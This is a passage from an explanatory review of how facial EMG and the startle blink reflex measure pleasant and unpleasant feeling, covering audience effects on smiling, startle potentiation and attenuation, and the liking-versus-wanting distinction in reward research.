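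Confusion also shows on the face. *The Automatic Detection of Cognition Using EEG and Facial Expressions* describes an experiment in which 28 students used a tutoring program and judges later labelled their states from video. Particular facial movements distinguished confusion, frustration and pleasure from a neutral state, but none distinguished boredom. A confused student may be enjoying the problem more than a bored student whose brow is smooth.

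Bright light makes people squint and draw their brows together, which shades the eyes. *Electromyographic Study for the Objective Evaluation of Glare-Induced Discomfort* reports a high correlation between activity in the muscles around the eye and rated discomfort from glare in patients with keratoconus, a disease that distorts the cornea. Glare is unpleasant, so this activity partly reflects unpleasant feeling, but it reveals little about the rest of the experience, since a person can squint in bright sun while enjoying a picnic.

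These other causes make results in emotion research hard to interpret. In *Temporal dynamics of positive emotion regulation*, corrugator activity rose by up to 24 per cent when people followed an instruction to transform a positive emotion, as the researchers had predicted. It also rose by up to 7 per cent when people tried to neutralise the emotion, which the researchers had not predicted. They attributed the smaller rise to attention or effort because it was late, weak and brief. They may well be right, but if researchers attribute the rises they expect to feeling and the others to effort, no result can count against the measure.

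*The Efficacy of Downward Counterfactual Thinking for Regulating Emotional Memories* found that imagining how a bad memory could have turned out worse produced more corrugator activity than two other techniques. Imagining a worse outcome is unpleasant, but it also takes effort. The paper proposes a better test, in which researchers collect ratings of both effort and negative feeling on every trial and check which one corrugator activity tracks.

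Reduced frowning is ambiguous in the same way. *The face of illusory truth* found less corrugator activity when 75 people judged statements they had seen ten minutes earlier than when they judged new ones. The difference was gone after a week. Familiar statements may feel slightly more pleasant, or they may just take less effort to read.

### Frowning at good and bad characters

A reader can frown at an angry character without being angry, and can disapprove of a character who is happy. Kloostra, Beulen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these reactions in *Corrugator activity reflects integrated simulation and multifaceted evaluation when processing affective language*. Sixty Dutch students read 64 short stories, each describing a character behaving well or badly, and rated the behaviour. They then read that the character was, for example, happy or frustrated, and finally learned why.

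The researchers expected two influences on the muscle. Readers might simulate the emotion, partly re-creating the state that a word such as "frustrated" describes. They might also evaluate the outcome, reacting to whether the character deserved it. Both influences make readers frown more at bad news than at good news about a good character, but they conflict when the character is bad, because bad news may then seem deserved. In earlier experiments, including the one about Mark, they seemed to cancel out. Kloostra and colleagues added the behaviour ratings to strengthen evaluation, and predicted that readers would now frown more at a bad character's happiness than at that character's frustration.

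The results, as percentages of resting activity, went the other way:

| | Emotion word | Reason for the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Good character, bad news | 131 | 142 |
| Good character, good news | 109 | 103 |
| Bad character, bad news | 126 | 120 |
| Bad character, good news | 115 | 116 |

Readers still frowned more at bad news than at good news for bad characters, though the difference was smaller than for good characters. Yet when they later rated how fair the endings were, they rated bad news for a bad character 2.9 points fairer than good news on a seven-point scale, so their frowns did not match their stated judgements. Kloostra and colleagues suggest that readers may have felt some empathy even for bad characters, or that the rating task may have interrupted their natural reactions to the story.

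A rough calculation shows how the two influences might have combined. If evaluation is equally strong for good and bad characters, then:

difference for good characters = simulation + evaluation

difference for bad characters = simulation − evaluation

At the emotion word, the reported differences were 22.7 and 11.3 percentage points, which gives about 17 points for simulation and 6 for evaluation. Once readers knew the reason, the differences were 39.0 and 3.9, which gives about 21 points for simulation and 18 for evaluation. On this reading, evaluation mattered much more when readers had something specific to evaluate. This fits an exploratory analysis in which the readers who believed most strongly that people should get what they deserve frowned more at a bad character's good fortune at that stage of the story.

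A corrugator response to a text may therefore reflect the valence of the words as well as the reader's own feeling. A reader could frown a lot at a novel about a miserable person while enjoying it.

### Smiling for an audience

Company affects smiling more than effort does. Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, showed 64 students a 13-minute tape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. A quarter came and watched alone. The others brought a friend. Some watched with the friend beside them, while others watched alone, believing that the friend was in another room, either watching the same tape or taking psychological tests. Fridlund recorded muscle activity over both cheeks but told the students that the electrodes detected brain waves, so they wouldn't think about their faces.

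The muscle figures below are converted back from the logarithmic scale on which he reported them.

| Viewing condition | Left cheek (µV) | Right cheek (µV) | Rated happiness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came alone and watched alone | 15 | 20 | 58 |
| Alone, friend supposedly taking tests | 18 | 20 | 61 |
| Alone, friend supposedly watching the tape | 27 | 26 | 54 |
| Friend in the room | 27 | 27 | 65 |

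Students who believed a friend was watching elsewhere smiled about as much as those with a friend beside them, and clearly more than those who had come alone. Fridlund acknowledges that the difference in smiling between students whose friend was taking tests and those who had come alone was too small to be convincing. Happiness ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. Neither did corrugator activity, which counts against the idea that some groups were more uncomfortable or concentrating harder.

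Fridlund argues that facial expressions are signals to other people, and that a smile offers or returns friendliness whatever the person is feeling. He proposes that people also smile in private because they are often in imagined company, as when they rehearse conversations, remember friends or talk to their pets and houseplants. *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery* (Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues, 1990) had already reported that people smiled more when they imagined enjoying themselves with others than when they imagined doing so alone. Fridlund also cites an experiment in which clips of a monkey, a dog and the ocean made solitary viewers equally happy, but only the animal clips made them smile much.

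Nobody can prove that a solitary person has no imaginary companion, so the theory could explain any private smile. Fridlund accepts that the theory may be untestable in the extreme case, but he replies that experimenters can still vary how social a situation is and check whether smiling changes too.

### Evidence that feeling still matters

Fridlund's experiment was better suited to detecting an effect of company than one of happiness. He assigned people to viewing conditions that differed in company and compared group averages. But he related happiness to smiling across different people, whose muscle readings and ratings are not strictly comparable, as he notes. His regression results imply that smiling shared about 16 per cent of its variance with viewing condition and 5 per cent with happiness. With 64 people, a 5 per cent link is too weak to distinguish from chance, but this is not evidence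 that happiness and smiling are unrelated.

Comparing each person with themselves avoids much of this problem. In the film experiments by Sato and colleagues, activity in both muscles changed with each viewer's own ratings. Fridlund could reply that the pleasant scenes also led viewers to imagine more company. This is harder to argue for the corrugator, because his experiment found no reliable effect of company on it.

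*The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State* (1994) tested Fridlund's claim by varying the strength of the emotional material, the viewer's relationship to the audience and how social the setting was. It concludes that both feeling and the social situation affect the intensity of expression. This is probably the most reasonable position, and it means researchers can compare smiles as signs of pleasure only when the company is the same.

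In conversation, the expressions people make for social reasons can hide the ones caused by their feelings. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, people on video calls reported very different feelings in conversations meant to make them angry and conversations meant to make them joyful. Their faces showed about as much joy in both, and the amount of anger they showed did not differ reliably.

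Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether faces reveal emotions at all. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued in a 2019 review that angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but often don't scowl, and that people also scowl for many other reasons. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* similarly concludes that the link between expression and feeling is moderate at best, but expresses hope that spontaneous reactions in everyday settings will be more informative than artificial laboratory ones.

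As with heart rate and skin conductance, much of this argument is about identifying named emotions, and valence is easier to measure. A valence measure can confuse anger with disgust without much harm, since both are unpleasant, but confusing anger with concentration is a serious error because concentration need not be unpleasant. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* compared students' reports with the output of face-reading software and found 84 per cent agreement for happiness but only 7 per cent for surprise, which can be pleasant or unpleasant.

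A cheek electrode over the zygomaticus may register amusement well but miss quieter kinds of pleasure. *More than just smiling* examined facial expressions of 22 positive emotions. Five, including admiration, had no specific facial behaviour, and another nine had patterns that did not uniquely involve smiling. Interest, for instance, went with horizontal head movements.

### Imitation and grimaces

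People tend to copy the faces they see. In experiments beginning in the 1980s, Ulf Dimberg found that photographs of happy faces increased viewers' zygomaticus activity and angry ones increased their corrugator activity. *Facial mimicry and the mirror neuron system* also found that zygomaticus activity increased in response to happy faces, along with the corrugator changes described earlier.

A happy face is also pleasant to see, so a smile in response could be imitation, pleasure or a friendly greeting. In *Simulated proximity enhances perceptual and physiological responses to emotional facial expressions*, the corrugator relaxed more when a happy face appeared close than when it appeared far away, although the expression was equally happy. This is slight evidence that the response is more than exact copying, which would not obviously produce the difference. A stronger feeling or closer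 attention might. Researchers who want to measure feeling can avoid most of the problem by using landscapes, sounds or tastes instead of faces.

Grimacing may raise zygomaticus readings in very unpleasant states. *Decoding pain through facial expressions* describes how people in pain grimace by lowering their brows, tightening their eyelids, raising their cheeks, lifting their upper lips and opening their mouths. Adding a corrugator recording does not always distinguish a grimace from a smile, because someone who smiles while concentrating may also frown.

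### People who feel more than they show

Even when viewing pictures, people often feel an emotion without visibly showing it. In *Proof-of-Concept Study*, a phone app showed people emotional photographs and analysed their faces on video. It detected no emotional response to 71 per cent of the pictures, although people usually reported the intended emotion. Facial EMG might have detected some of these responses, but only if a signal reached the facial muscles.

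The gap between what people feel and what their faces show is wider in some groups. Ann Kring and colleagues found in the 1990s that people with schizophrenia showed less emotion on their faces than other people while watching films, but reported similar feelings. A researcher who relied on their expressions would have concluded that they felt less. Age may also matter. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* describes a weak link between what older adults feel and what they show, although many earlier studies found older and younger adults equally expressive.

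Parkinson's disease reduces facial movement, including the imitation of other people's expressions, but it may not affect every muscle equally. *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease* recorded patients and a comparison group while they observed emotional speech and song. Corrugator activity rose for sad and fearful performances and fell for happy ones, with no reliable difference between the groups. Electrodes can therefore detect different corrugator responses to sad and happy material even when a patient's expression does not visibly change.

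## How pleasant and unpleasant states change the startle reflex

Corrugator and zygomaticus readings depend on the muscles of expression, which some people use much less than others. The startle blink requires no expression and follows a sudden loud noise within about 50 milliseconds, too fast to be deliberate. The blink is usually larger if the noise comes during an unpleasant state and smaller if it comes during a pleasant one. Researchers call this affective startle modulation. An increase relative to a neutral state is called potentiation, and a decrease is called attenuation.

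### From the ear to the eyelid

A startle is a rapid series of muscle contractions that begins at the head and spreads down the body. *The Walla Emotion Model (WEM)* describes a 1951 experiment in which Brown and colleagues measured how high 30 rats jumped at a loud noise. The 15 rats that had gone through four days of fear conditioning jumped higher than the others. In people, researchers record the activity of orbicularis oculi, the muscle that closes the eyelids, because it contracts soonest and keeps responding longest when the noise is repeated.

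The noise is called a startle probe. *Neural mechanisms of emotion-modulated startle reflexes* gives its usual loudness as 90 to 110 decibels and its usual duration as 20 to 500 milliseconds. A common choice is a 50-millisecond burst of white noise at about 105 decibels.

The startle blink pathway has only a few connections. As Hartman and colleagues describe it, signals from the ear reach the cochlear nucleus, the first relay for sound in the brainstem. They then pass to the nucleus reticularis pontis caudalis (PnC), a group of cells lower in the brain than any area that plans expressions, and on to the facial nerve, which makes orbicularis oculi contract. The same branch of the nerve also supplies the corrugator, so a frown and a startle blink share only the last stage of their pathways.

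The startle circuit may also include a neighbouring group of cells, the reticulotegmental nucleus. *A Brainstem reticulotegmental neural ensemble drives acoustic startle reflexes* reports that activating these cells with light produced a startle in mice, and silencing or killing them made startles smaller. The two nuclei lie so close together that some older experiments on the PnC may have affected both. But the mouse experiments recorded neck and hind-leg muscles, so they do not show whether the reticulotegmental nucleus contributes to the blink.

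To record the reflex, researchers place two electrodes under one eye and filter, rectify and smooth the signal, much as they do for the corrugator. In *Intraindividual Variability Matters for the Correspondence Between Subjective Arousal, Valence, and Physiological Responses*, Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2026) measured the rise from the start of each blink to its peak between 20 and 150 milliseconds after the noise. They discarded a trial if the person blinked in the 50 milliseconds before the noise.

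Some people's blinks are many times larger than others', so laboratories often convert blink sizes to T-scores. A T-score is a z-score, like those used for facial EMG, multiplied by 10 and added to 50, so a blink one standard deviation above a person's average scores 60.

### The amygdala and the nucleus accumbens

Emotion can affect the reflex at the PnC. Hartman and colleagues describe direct connections to the PnC from the central nucleus of the amygdala and from the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. The amygdala is a structure in the temporal lobe that responds to important events, and the bed nucleus is a small region closely linked to it. If these inputs have already made the PnC more excitable when the noise arrives, the same noise produces a larger blink.

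The evidence for potentiation comes mainly from studies of damage to the amygdala or its connections. In animals, interrupting the path from the amygdala's central nucleus abolishes potentiation. Hartman and colleagues also cite three human studies, from 1996 to 2004, in which brain damage that included the amygdala abolished potentiation during unpleasant stimuli. Human brain injuries are rarely confined to one structure, so these studies identify the structures involved less precisely than the animal experiments do.

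The effect of temporal lobe damage on startle may also depend on which side is damaged. *Additive Effects of Threat-of-Shock and Picture Valence on Startle Reflex Modulation* (Bublatzky, Guerra and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier research on patients who had part of one temporal lobe surgically removed. Removal on the left impaired startle potentiation when patients expected an electric shock, while removal on the right impaired the effect of emotional pictures. Expecting harm and looking at a picture of it may therefore enlarge the blink through partly different brain pathways.

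Brain scans provide weaker support. In *Neural substrates of individual differences in human fear learning*, people whose blinks showed more learned fear also had more activity in the right amygdala (r = .37). The correlation was the same for part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Each correlation accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences between people, and neither shows that the region caused the potentiation.

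Hartman and colleagues review evidence that the amygdala responds to both pleasant and unpleasant things, and that different neurons within it respond more to one or the other. Overall amygdala activity alone therefore can't show whether a person feels displeasure or whether the blink will grow or shrink.

Pleasant states seem to reduce startle through a different brain region. Koch, Schmid and Schnitzler (1996), in *Pleasure-attenuation of startle is disrupted by lesions of the nucleus accumbens*, trained rats to associate a signal with reward. The signal reduced startle in rats given a sham operation and in rats with amygdala lesions, but not in rats whose nucleus accumbens, a reward-related region deep in the forebrain, had received a toxin that destroys fibres carrying dopamine and noradrenaline.

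Startle attenuation therefore involves more than a reduction in the amygdala's usual effect. Hartman and colleagues suggest that it may depend on connections between the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the bed nucleus. The results from rats with amygdala lesions cast doubt on the amygdala's role in this pathway, unless the lesions spared the relevant cells.

Koch and colleagues also point out that the startle test has an advantage over most tests of reward, which measure how much an animal does to obtain something. A drug that makes a rat restless could increase lever-pressing without making the reward better. In the startle test, reward weakens the startle response, so restlessness is less likely to produce a false result.

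The prefrontal cortex also seems to contribute in people. *Diminished appetitive startle modulation following targeted inhibition of prefrontal cortex* found that pictures had little more than half as large an effect on the blink after temporary inhibition of prefrontal areas as after a sham treatment. The reduction was in the effect of pleasant pictures. The weakening of the blink by pleasant pictures may therefore depend partly on how people evaluate them, even though the reflex itself runs through the brainstem.

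### Blinks during emotional pictures

In 1988 Vrana, Spence and Lang reported the experiment on which most later work is based. They showed people pleasant, neutral and unpleasant photographs and used unexpected bursts of white noise to make them blink. Blinks were largest during unpleasant pictures, intermediate during neutral ones and smallest during pleasant ones. *Physiological Measures of Emotion*, a university textbook chapter, lists mutilations, snakes and spiders among the unpleasant pictures in this line of research, and erotica, food and children among the pleasant ones.

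Pleasant and unpleasant pictures both raise skin conductance, but they change the startle blink in opposite directions, as expected of a measure of valence.

Hartman and colleagues repeated the design with 36 people, using an infrared sensor instead of electrodes. They had planned for a medium-sized effect, but the difference in startle blinks between unpleasant and pleasant pictures was large (d = 1.56). This is the most favourable comparison because it combines potentiation by unpleasant pictures with attenuation by pleasant ones. They also excluded 7 of the original 43 participants because they produced too few usable blinks.

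Hartman and colleagues cite experiments in which films, mental images, music, sounds, smells and pain affected the blink, as photographs do. *Affect and the Startle Reflex* (2010), a review first printed in 1999, describes the effect as highly replicable and notes that this is relatively rare in psychology.

*Probe P3 and blinks* (Schupp, Cuthbert and colleagues, 1997) tested whether the blink merely shows how much attention a picture leaves for the noise. The study measured both the blink and the P3 in response to the same noise. The P3 is an electrical brain response roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, which researchers use as a sign of attention. It was smaller during both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than during neutral ones, so it mainly followed arousal, but the blink was larger during unpleasant pictures than during pleasant ones. Attention alone would not easily explain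 both results.

### Motivational priming

Lang, Bradley and Cuthbert explain these results with a theory called motivational priming, which they set out in 1990 and again in *A Motivational Analysis of Emotion* (1992). They propose that the brain has an aversive system for defence and an appetitive system for approaching good things. An active system strengthens the reflexes that serve it and weakens those that serve the other. Applied to startle, the argument has three premises:

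1. The startle blink is a defensive reflex.
2. Unpleasant states activate the defensive system.
3. Pleasant states activate the appetitive system, which opposes defence.

If all three are true, unpleasant states should enlarge the blink and pleasant ones should reduce it. Researchers have also tested some of the theory's more specific predictions by varying the meaning of the noise, the kind of unpleasant state and the kind of pleasure.

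#### Is the blink defensive?

The startle blink is plausibly defensive, since closing the eyes protects them, but the noise that triggers it can also be useful to the listener, for example as a signal to act. Panayiotou, Witvliet and colleagues (2011), in *A startling absence of emotion effects*, asked people to imagine emotional situations and to respond as fast as they could when they heard the startle noise. Heart rate and ratings showed that the imagined situations had changed both valence and arousal. Blinks were larger during imagery than at baseline, but neither valence nor arousal reliably affected them. A second experiment, designed to bring out any effect of valence, gave the same result.

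Panayiotou and colleagues suggest that preparing to act on the noise replaced a defensive state with an active one. This would fit motivational priming, because the reflex would no longer serve only defence. It also means that affective modulation can disappear while the emotion remains.

Paying attention to the noise is probably not enough to stop pleasantness from affecting the blink. In *Probing affective pictures*, Cuthbert, Schupp and colleagues (1998) gave half their participants a task that required attention to the noises and told the other half to ignore them. Blinks varied with the pleasantness of the pictures in both groups. Panayiotou and colleagues may have found no such effect because their task required a fast movement, but they also used imagery instead of pictures, so the two experiments do not show which difference was responsible.

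The meaning of the stimulus can also change the blink directly. In *Startle Reflex Modification*, researchers gave two groups different descriptions of the same air puff. In the group given a neutral description, blinks depended on whether people were attending to touch or sound. Blinks were larger overall when the description was negative, and larger still when people attended to the unpleasant stimulus.

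This result is also compatible with an account of priming that is not purely motor. *Effect of Emotional Picture Viewing on Voluntary Eyeblinks* (Karla, Ruusuvirta and Wikgren, 2014) describes the view that unpleasant states direct attention towards potentially harmful things, including a startling noise. On this view, the noise has a stronger effect because the brain processes it more thoroughly. In a motor account, the unpleasant state makes the blink itself easier to trigger. Both accounts predict larger blinks in unpleasant states, so the basic picture experiment cannot distinguish them.

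#### Do unpleasant states prime defence?

Unpleasant states enlarge the startle blink most clearly when they involve danger to the person. Bublatzky and colleagues showed a continuous stream of pictures, each for four seconds, inside a coloured frame. One colour meant that an electric shock might come, and the other meant safety. They gave no shocks, but blinks were considerably larger when the frame signalled threat. Participants rated the threat periods as more unpleasant and more arousing than the safe ones, so either unpleasantness or arousal could have contributed to the larger blinks.

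During threat, blinks were still larger for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones, by about as much as during safety. The effects of threat and picture valence seemed to add together, and blinks during pleasant pictures under threat were larger than blinks during unpleasant pictures in safety. Someone who knew only which picture was on the screen could easily misinterpret the size of a blink.

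Bublatzky and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pleasant pictures no longer reduced the blink when the pictures themselves signalled a possible shock. This suggests that the reflex depends on what a picture means to the person at the time, not just on its usual pleasantness.

However, unpleasant states do not all affect startle in the same way. In *Facial Expression Recognition, Fear Conditioning, and Startle Modulation in Female Subjects*, girls with and without conduct disorder viewed emotional pictures. Their startle blinks were larger for fearful and disgusting pictures than for neutral ones, but the paper reports no such difference for sad pictures. Blinks were also larger for disgusting pictures than for sad ones. Sadness is unpleasant but does not obviously call for defence, so startle may be a poor measure of it.

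Blink size and self-reports can differ on whether a signal is pleasant or unpleasant. Andreatta and colleagues (2010) found that a signal people had learned to associate with the start of a shock enlarged the blink, while one associated with relief after the shock reduced it. Yet people rated both signals negatively. The relief signal may have produced a pleasant reaction that did not appear in the ratings. Alternatively, the reflex may depend on whether danger is approaching or receding, which often, but not always, matches how people feel. The experiment alone cannot show which measure correctly indicates valence.

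#### Do pleasant states prime the opposite of defence?

The rat experiments support the idea of a separate appetitive influence, since damage to the accumbens removed the attenuation of startle and damage to the amygdala did not. The human evidence depends heavily on the choice of pictures. *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement* compared five picture categories and found that blinks were smallest for erotic couples and largest for threat and mutilation.

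If pleasure alone weakened the startle blink, pictures of smiling babies and sunny beaches should weaken it about as much as equally pleasant erotica. Researchers generally choose erotica because it produces a stronger effect, which is easier to detect, but this leaves milder pleasures less well tested.

### Arousal and quiet pleasure

Cuthbert, Bradley and Lang (1996), in *Probing Picture Perception*, tested whether affective modulation becomes stronger as pictures become more arousing. They found that highly arousing unpleasant pictures enlarged the blink and highly arousing pleasant ones reduced it, with both quieter and louder probes. The pattern was not reliable at lower arousal. In a later test of their findings, medium-arousal pleasant pictures produced larger blinks than equally arousing unpleasant ones when the probes were 80 or 95 decibels, the reverse of the usual pattern.

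A simple equation shows how the blink could depend on arousal without being a measure of it:

change in blink = −k × valence × arousal

Suppose valence runs from −1 to +1, arousal runs from 0 to 1, and k is 10 T-score points. These numbers are invented, and the true relation may not have this exact form. An exciting pleasant picture with a valence of 0.8 and an arousal of 0.8 would reduce the blink by 6.4 points. A contented evening with the same valence but an arousal of 0.1 would reduce it by only 0.8 points.

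The smaller change would be almost impossible to detect in one person. If individual blinks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a researcher would need about 20 blinks in each condition for a difference of 6.4 points to be twice its standard error, and about 1,250 for a difference of 0.8 points. Koppold and colleagues recorded 12 blinks in each picture category, which is fairly typical, so a lack of attenuation in such a session would be very weak evidence that someone was not content.

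The equation also explains why an experiment can find no overall effect of arousal. Hartman and colleagues describe research by Anders and colleagues, who showed pictures to 12 people and played sounds to 22. Blinks were larger for negative than for positive material but did not differ between high and low arousal. Blink size also correlated more strongly with people's valence ratings than with their arousal ratings. These results are encouraging for a measure of valence, but opposite effects of arousal may have cancelled out in the average, as they may have for the corrugator in the experiment with video clips.

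The startle blink seems to follow a different pattern during imagery. Panayiotou and colleagues summarise earlier research in which valence and arousal each affected the blink while people imagined emotional scenes. If arousal enlarges the blink during pleasant imagery too, an exciting daydream may reduce the blink only slightly or not at all. The textbook's description of startle as a pure measure of valence at high arousal therefore fits pictures better than emotional experience in general.

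### Before and just after a picture appears

Researchers also have to decide when to sound the noise. For roughly the first half-second after a picture appears, while the brain is still taking it in, the blink depends more on attention than on valence. A picture that attracts attention tends to reduce the blink at this stage, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. The difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures usually emerges later, so researchers tend to wait. Bublatzky and colleagues sounded the noise 1 to 2 seconds after a picture appeared, and Koppold and colleagues waited 4.5 or 5.5 seconds.

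The point at which valence starts to affect the blink can depend on the task. In *The varying time courses of attentional and affective modulation*, people judged how long some of the pictures lasted. Valence affected the blink only at the later probes when they had to attend to both positive and negative pictures, but it also did so at the early probes when they had to attend to only one kind. Knowing which kind to attend to may help people sort the pictures sooner.

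Attention still has some effect after the first half-second. In the picture experiment, blurring and shrinking the images made blinks slightly larger overall, perhaps because the images were less absorbing, but it did not reliably change the effect of picture category.

#### Waiting for something good

Anticipation is a more serious problem for interpreting the blink. In one experiment on men with a strong fear of snakes, a light signaled whether the next picture would show a snake, an erotic scene or a household object. The men waited six seconds and then saw the picture for another six. While they waited, their blinks were larger for both snakes and erotica than for household objects. Once the picture appeared, their blinks were still larger for snakes but were smaller for erotica.

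Waiting for an erotic picture enlarged the men's startle blink, although viewing the picture reduced it. Arousal during the wait or preparation for whatever was coming could explain this. Some of the men may also have found the wait tense, even though they looked forward to the picture.

Part of the difference may come from the neutral condition. In another experiment, blinks became steadily smaller as a neutral picture approached, which the researchers attributed to a shift of attention from hearing to vision. Blinks before emotional pictures did not change over time, so by the end they were larger than the neutral ones and could count as potentiated even though they had not grown.

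These results are hard to reconcile with Koch's experiment, in which rats startled less during a signal for reward. The studies differ in many ways, including the reward, the timing and the species, and it is unclear which difference matters. In practice, a large blink in someone who is waiting could reflect dread or eager anticipation.

Warnings can also change the response to the picture that follows. In one comparison, violent pictures enlarged the blink when they came without warning, but not when a colour had signalled them in advance. The experiment that tracked blinks before neutral pictures also found no potentiation during unpleasant pictures that followed a warning. People may prepare themselves for an unpleasant picture, which could reduce their displeasure or only their defensive reaction, and the lack of potentiation is consistent with both.

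### Repeated noises

The blink shrinks as the noise is repeated, a process called habituation. This decline can look like an emotional effect if the pictures are badly ordered. Suppose a person's blinks start at 100 microvolts and shrink by 2 microvolts with each of 24 noises, regardless of the picture. If the eight unpleasant pictures came first and the eight pleasant ones last, the blinks would average 93 microvolts for the unpleasant pictures and 61 for the pleasant ones.

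Mixing the picture categories throughout the session prevents most of this error. Many laboratories also sound several noises (Koppold and colleagues used eight) before the first picture, when the decline tends to be steepest.

Neither precaution stops the emotional effect itself from weakening. Bublatzky and colleagues divided their session into thirds and found that picture valence reliably affected the blink in the first two but not in the last, when the threat of shock still had a clear effect. People saw the set of pictures four times, so they may have become used to the pictures as well as the noise. A longer session provides more blinks to average, but the later ones may contain less information about valence.

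The noise is also unpleasant, so the method can alter the state it is supposed to measure. Lissek (2004) notes that signals that a shock, air blast or loud noise is about to come all enlarge the startle response. Participants in a startle experiment know that another loud noise could come at any moment. Even the neutral pictures may therefore appear in a mildly threatening setting, and a relaxed, pleasant mood may not last beyond the first few noises.

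Lissek proposes air puffs as a less aversive alternative to loud noise. Bublatzky and colleagues found that pictures still affected the blink when people faced a much stronger threat than a loud noise. A tense session therefore does not necessarily hide the difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures, though it may change how people feel about all of them.

### The size of potentiation and attenuation

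Summaries often describe potentiation and attenuation as if they were equally dependable. The results of Bublatzky and colleagues allow a direct comparison. When two conditions are compared in the same people, dividing the F statistic by the number of participants and taking the square root gives an effect size:

d = √(F / n)

This version of d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of people's differences. With 33 participants, the values are as follows.

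| Comparison | F | d |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of shock and safety | 65.76 | 1.41 |
| Unpleasant and pleasant pictures | 17.38 | 0.73 |
| Neutral and pleasant pictures (attenuation) | 6.33 | 0.44 |
| Unpleasant and neutral pictures (potentiation) | 2.08 | 0.25 |

Attenuation was statistically significant but potentiation was not. *The effect of ketamine on affective modulation of the startle reflex* found a similar imbalance before participants received any drug. Blinks during pleasant pictures were 2.79 T-score points smaller than during neutral ones and 4.49 points smaller than during unpleasant ones, so potentiation was 1.70 points, which was not significant in that session. Across all three sessions combined, blinks were reliably larger for unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones.

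Potentiation can also be stronger than attenuation. The girls in the conduct disorder research showed clear potentiation for fearful and disgusting pictures, but the paper reports no significant attenuation for pleasant ones relative to neutral ones. Researchers would presumably not show erotica to participants of that age, which may explain the difference. Mildly pleasant "neutral" pictures can hide relaxation of the corrugator, and they would also make startle attenuation seem smaller and potentiation larger.

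No meta-analysis from 2024 to 2026 appears to estimate separately how much unpleasant pictures enlarge the blink and how much pleasant pictures reduce it. An average would depend on how many of the pooled experiments used erotica, mutilation or milder pictures. Comparing unpleasant with pleasant pictures gives more dependable results than comparing either kind with neutral pictures, but it cannot show whether displeasure enlarged the blink, pleasure reduced it, or both.

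### Group averages and single blinks

Koppold and colleagues provide the largest recent test of whether startle blinks vary with people's own ratings. They reanalysed recordings from nearly 700 people and analysed individual blinks for about 400 of them. Participants had viewed threatening, neutral and erotic pictures and rated them afterwards. The erotic pictures were matched to their sexual preference.

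The researchers compared every trial with every other trial. If the blink follows valence, pictures with similar ratings should produce blinks of similar size. They calculated the similarity of two ratings as:

similarity = highest possible value − |rating on trial i − rating on trial j|

They then compared the similarities between ratings with the similarities between blinks. The two correlated strongly (.69) when they first averaged the blinks across people, but when they compared the trials within each person before averaging, the mean correlation was .004, too small to distinguish from zero.

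Another pattern fitted individuals slightly better, though the mean correlation was still only .041. In this pattern, blinks during pleasant pictures resembled one another, while blinks during unpleasant pictures varied more. Koppold and colleagues suggest that the similarity among pleasant trials may be a floor effect, because blinks that are all small have little room to differ. In a second sample of 64 people, the relation between blinks and valence partly replicated for sounds but not for pictures or imagery. That experiment used quieter probes and a longer session, which may have weakened the effect.

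These results are consistent with the average difference between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Blink size varies for many reasons, and a comparison of two blinks includes the random variation in both, so a real effect could produce a very low correlation within a person. As with facial EMG, averaging across people removes most of this variation. The strong group correlation therefore shows that valence has a consistent average effect, but one unusually large blink gives a researcher very little basis for concluding that the person felt bad at that moment.

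## Whether the measures register liking or wanting

Liking is the pleasure of having a reward, and wanting is the motivational pull towards it. Erotic pictures usually reduce the startle blink, but the people looking at them may be enjoying the pictures, wanting sex, or both. A brow that relaxes at the sight of cake is ambiguous in the same way. Because people mostly want what they like, an experiment can show that a measure follows valence without showing whether it follows liking or wanting. The difference matters when someone badly wants something but gets little pleasure from it, because a measure of wanting would then overestimate how good the person feels.

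### Taste reactions in rats

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson developed the distinction while studying dopamine, which most researchers in the 1980s believed produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* explains why this belief fitted addiction badly. If dopamine caused pleasure, and repeated drug use made the dopamine system more sensitive, addicted people should enjoy each dose more and be able to manage with less, which nobody thought was the case.

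Testing the belief required a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal would work for food. In the taste reactivity test, researchers put a solution directly into a rat's mouth and watch its face and body. A sweet taste makes the rat lick its lips and relax its facial muscles. Researchers have also used the method with human infants. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that these reactions are a better index of liking than the amount eaten, because the animal does not have to approach the food or choose to swallow it.

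*Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus increased dopamine release and made animals eat more, but did not change their facial reactions to the food. The animals seemed to want the food more without liking it more. In other experiments, destroying a rat's dopamine neurons left its reactions to sweet food intact. Stimulating opioid receptors in certain small brain areas, including part of the nucleus accumbens (the region that startle attenuation depends on in rats), strengthened the pleasant reactions and also increased eating.

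Some animal evidence suggests that dopamine does contribute to pleasure. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts get shorter when researchers dilute a sugar solution. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, drugs that block one class of dopamine receptor also shorten the bursts, as if the solution had become less sweet. Berridge's side can reply that licking is voluntary and so also depends on motivation. The disagreement is partly about which mouth movement is the better sign of pleasure, and dopamine experiments alone cannot settle that.

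### Facial muscles before and during a reward

Korb and colleagues adapted this approach to people, using facial EMG instead of watching for lip-licking. Of 131 healthy volunteers, 42 took 400 milligrams of amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, 44 took 50 milligrams of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 45 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which.

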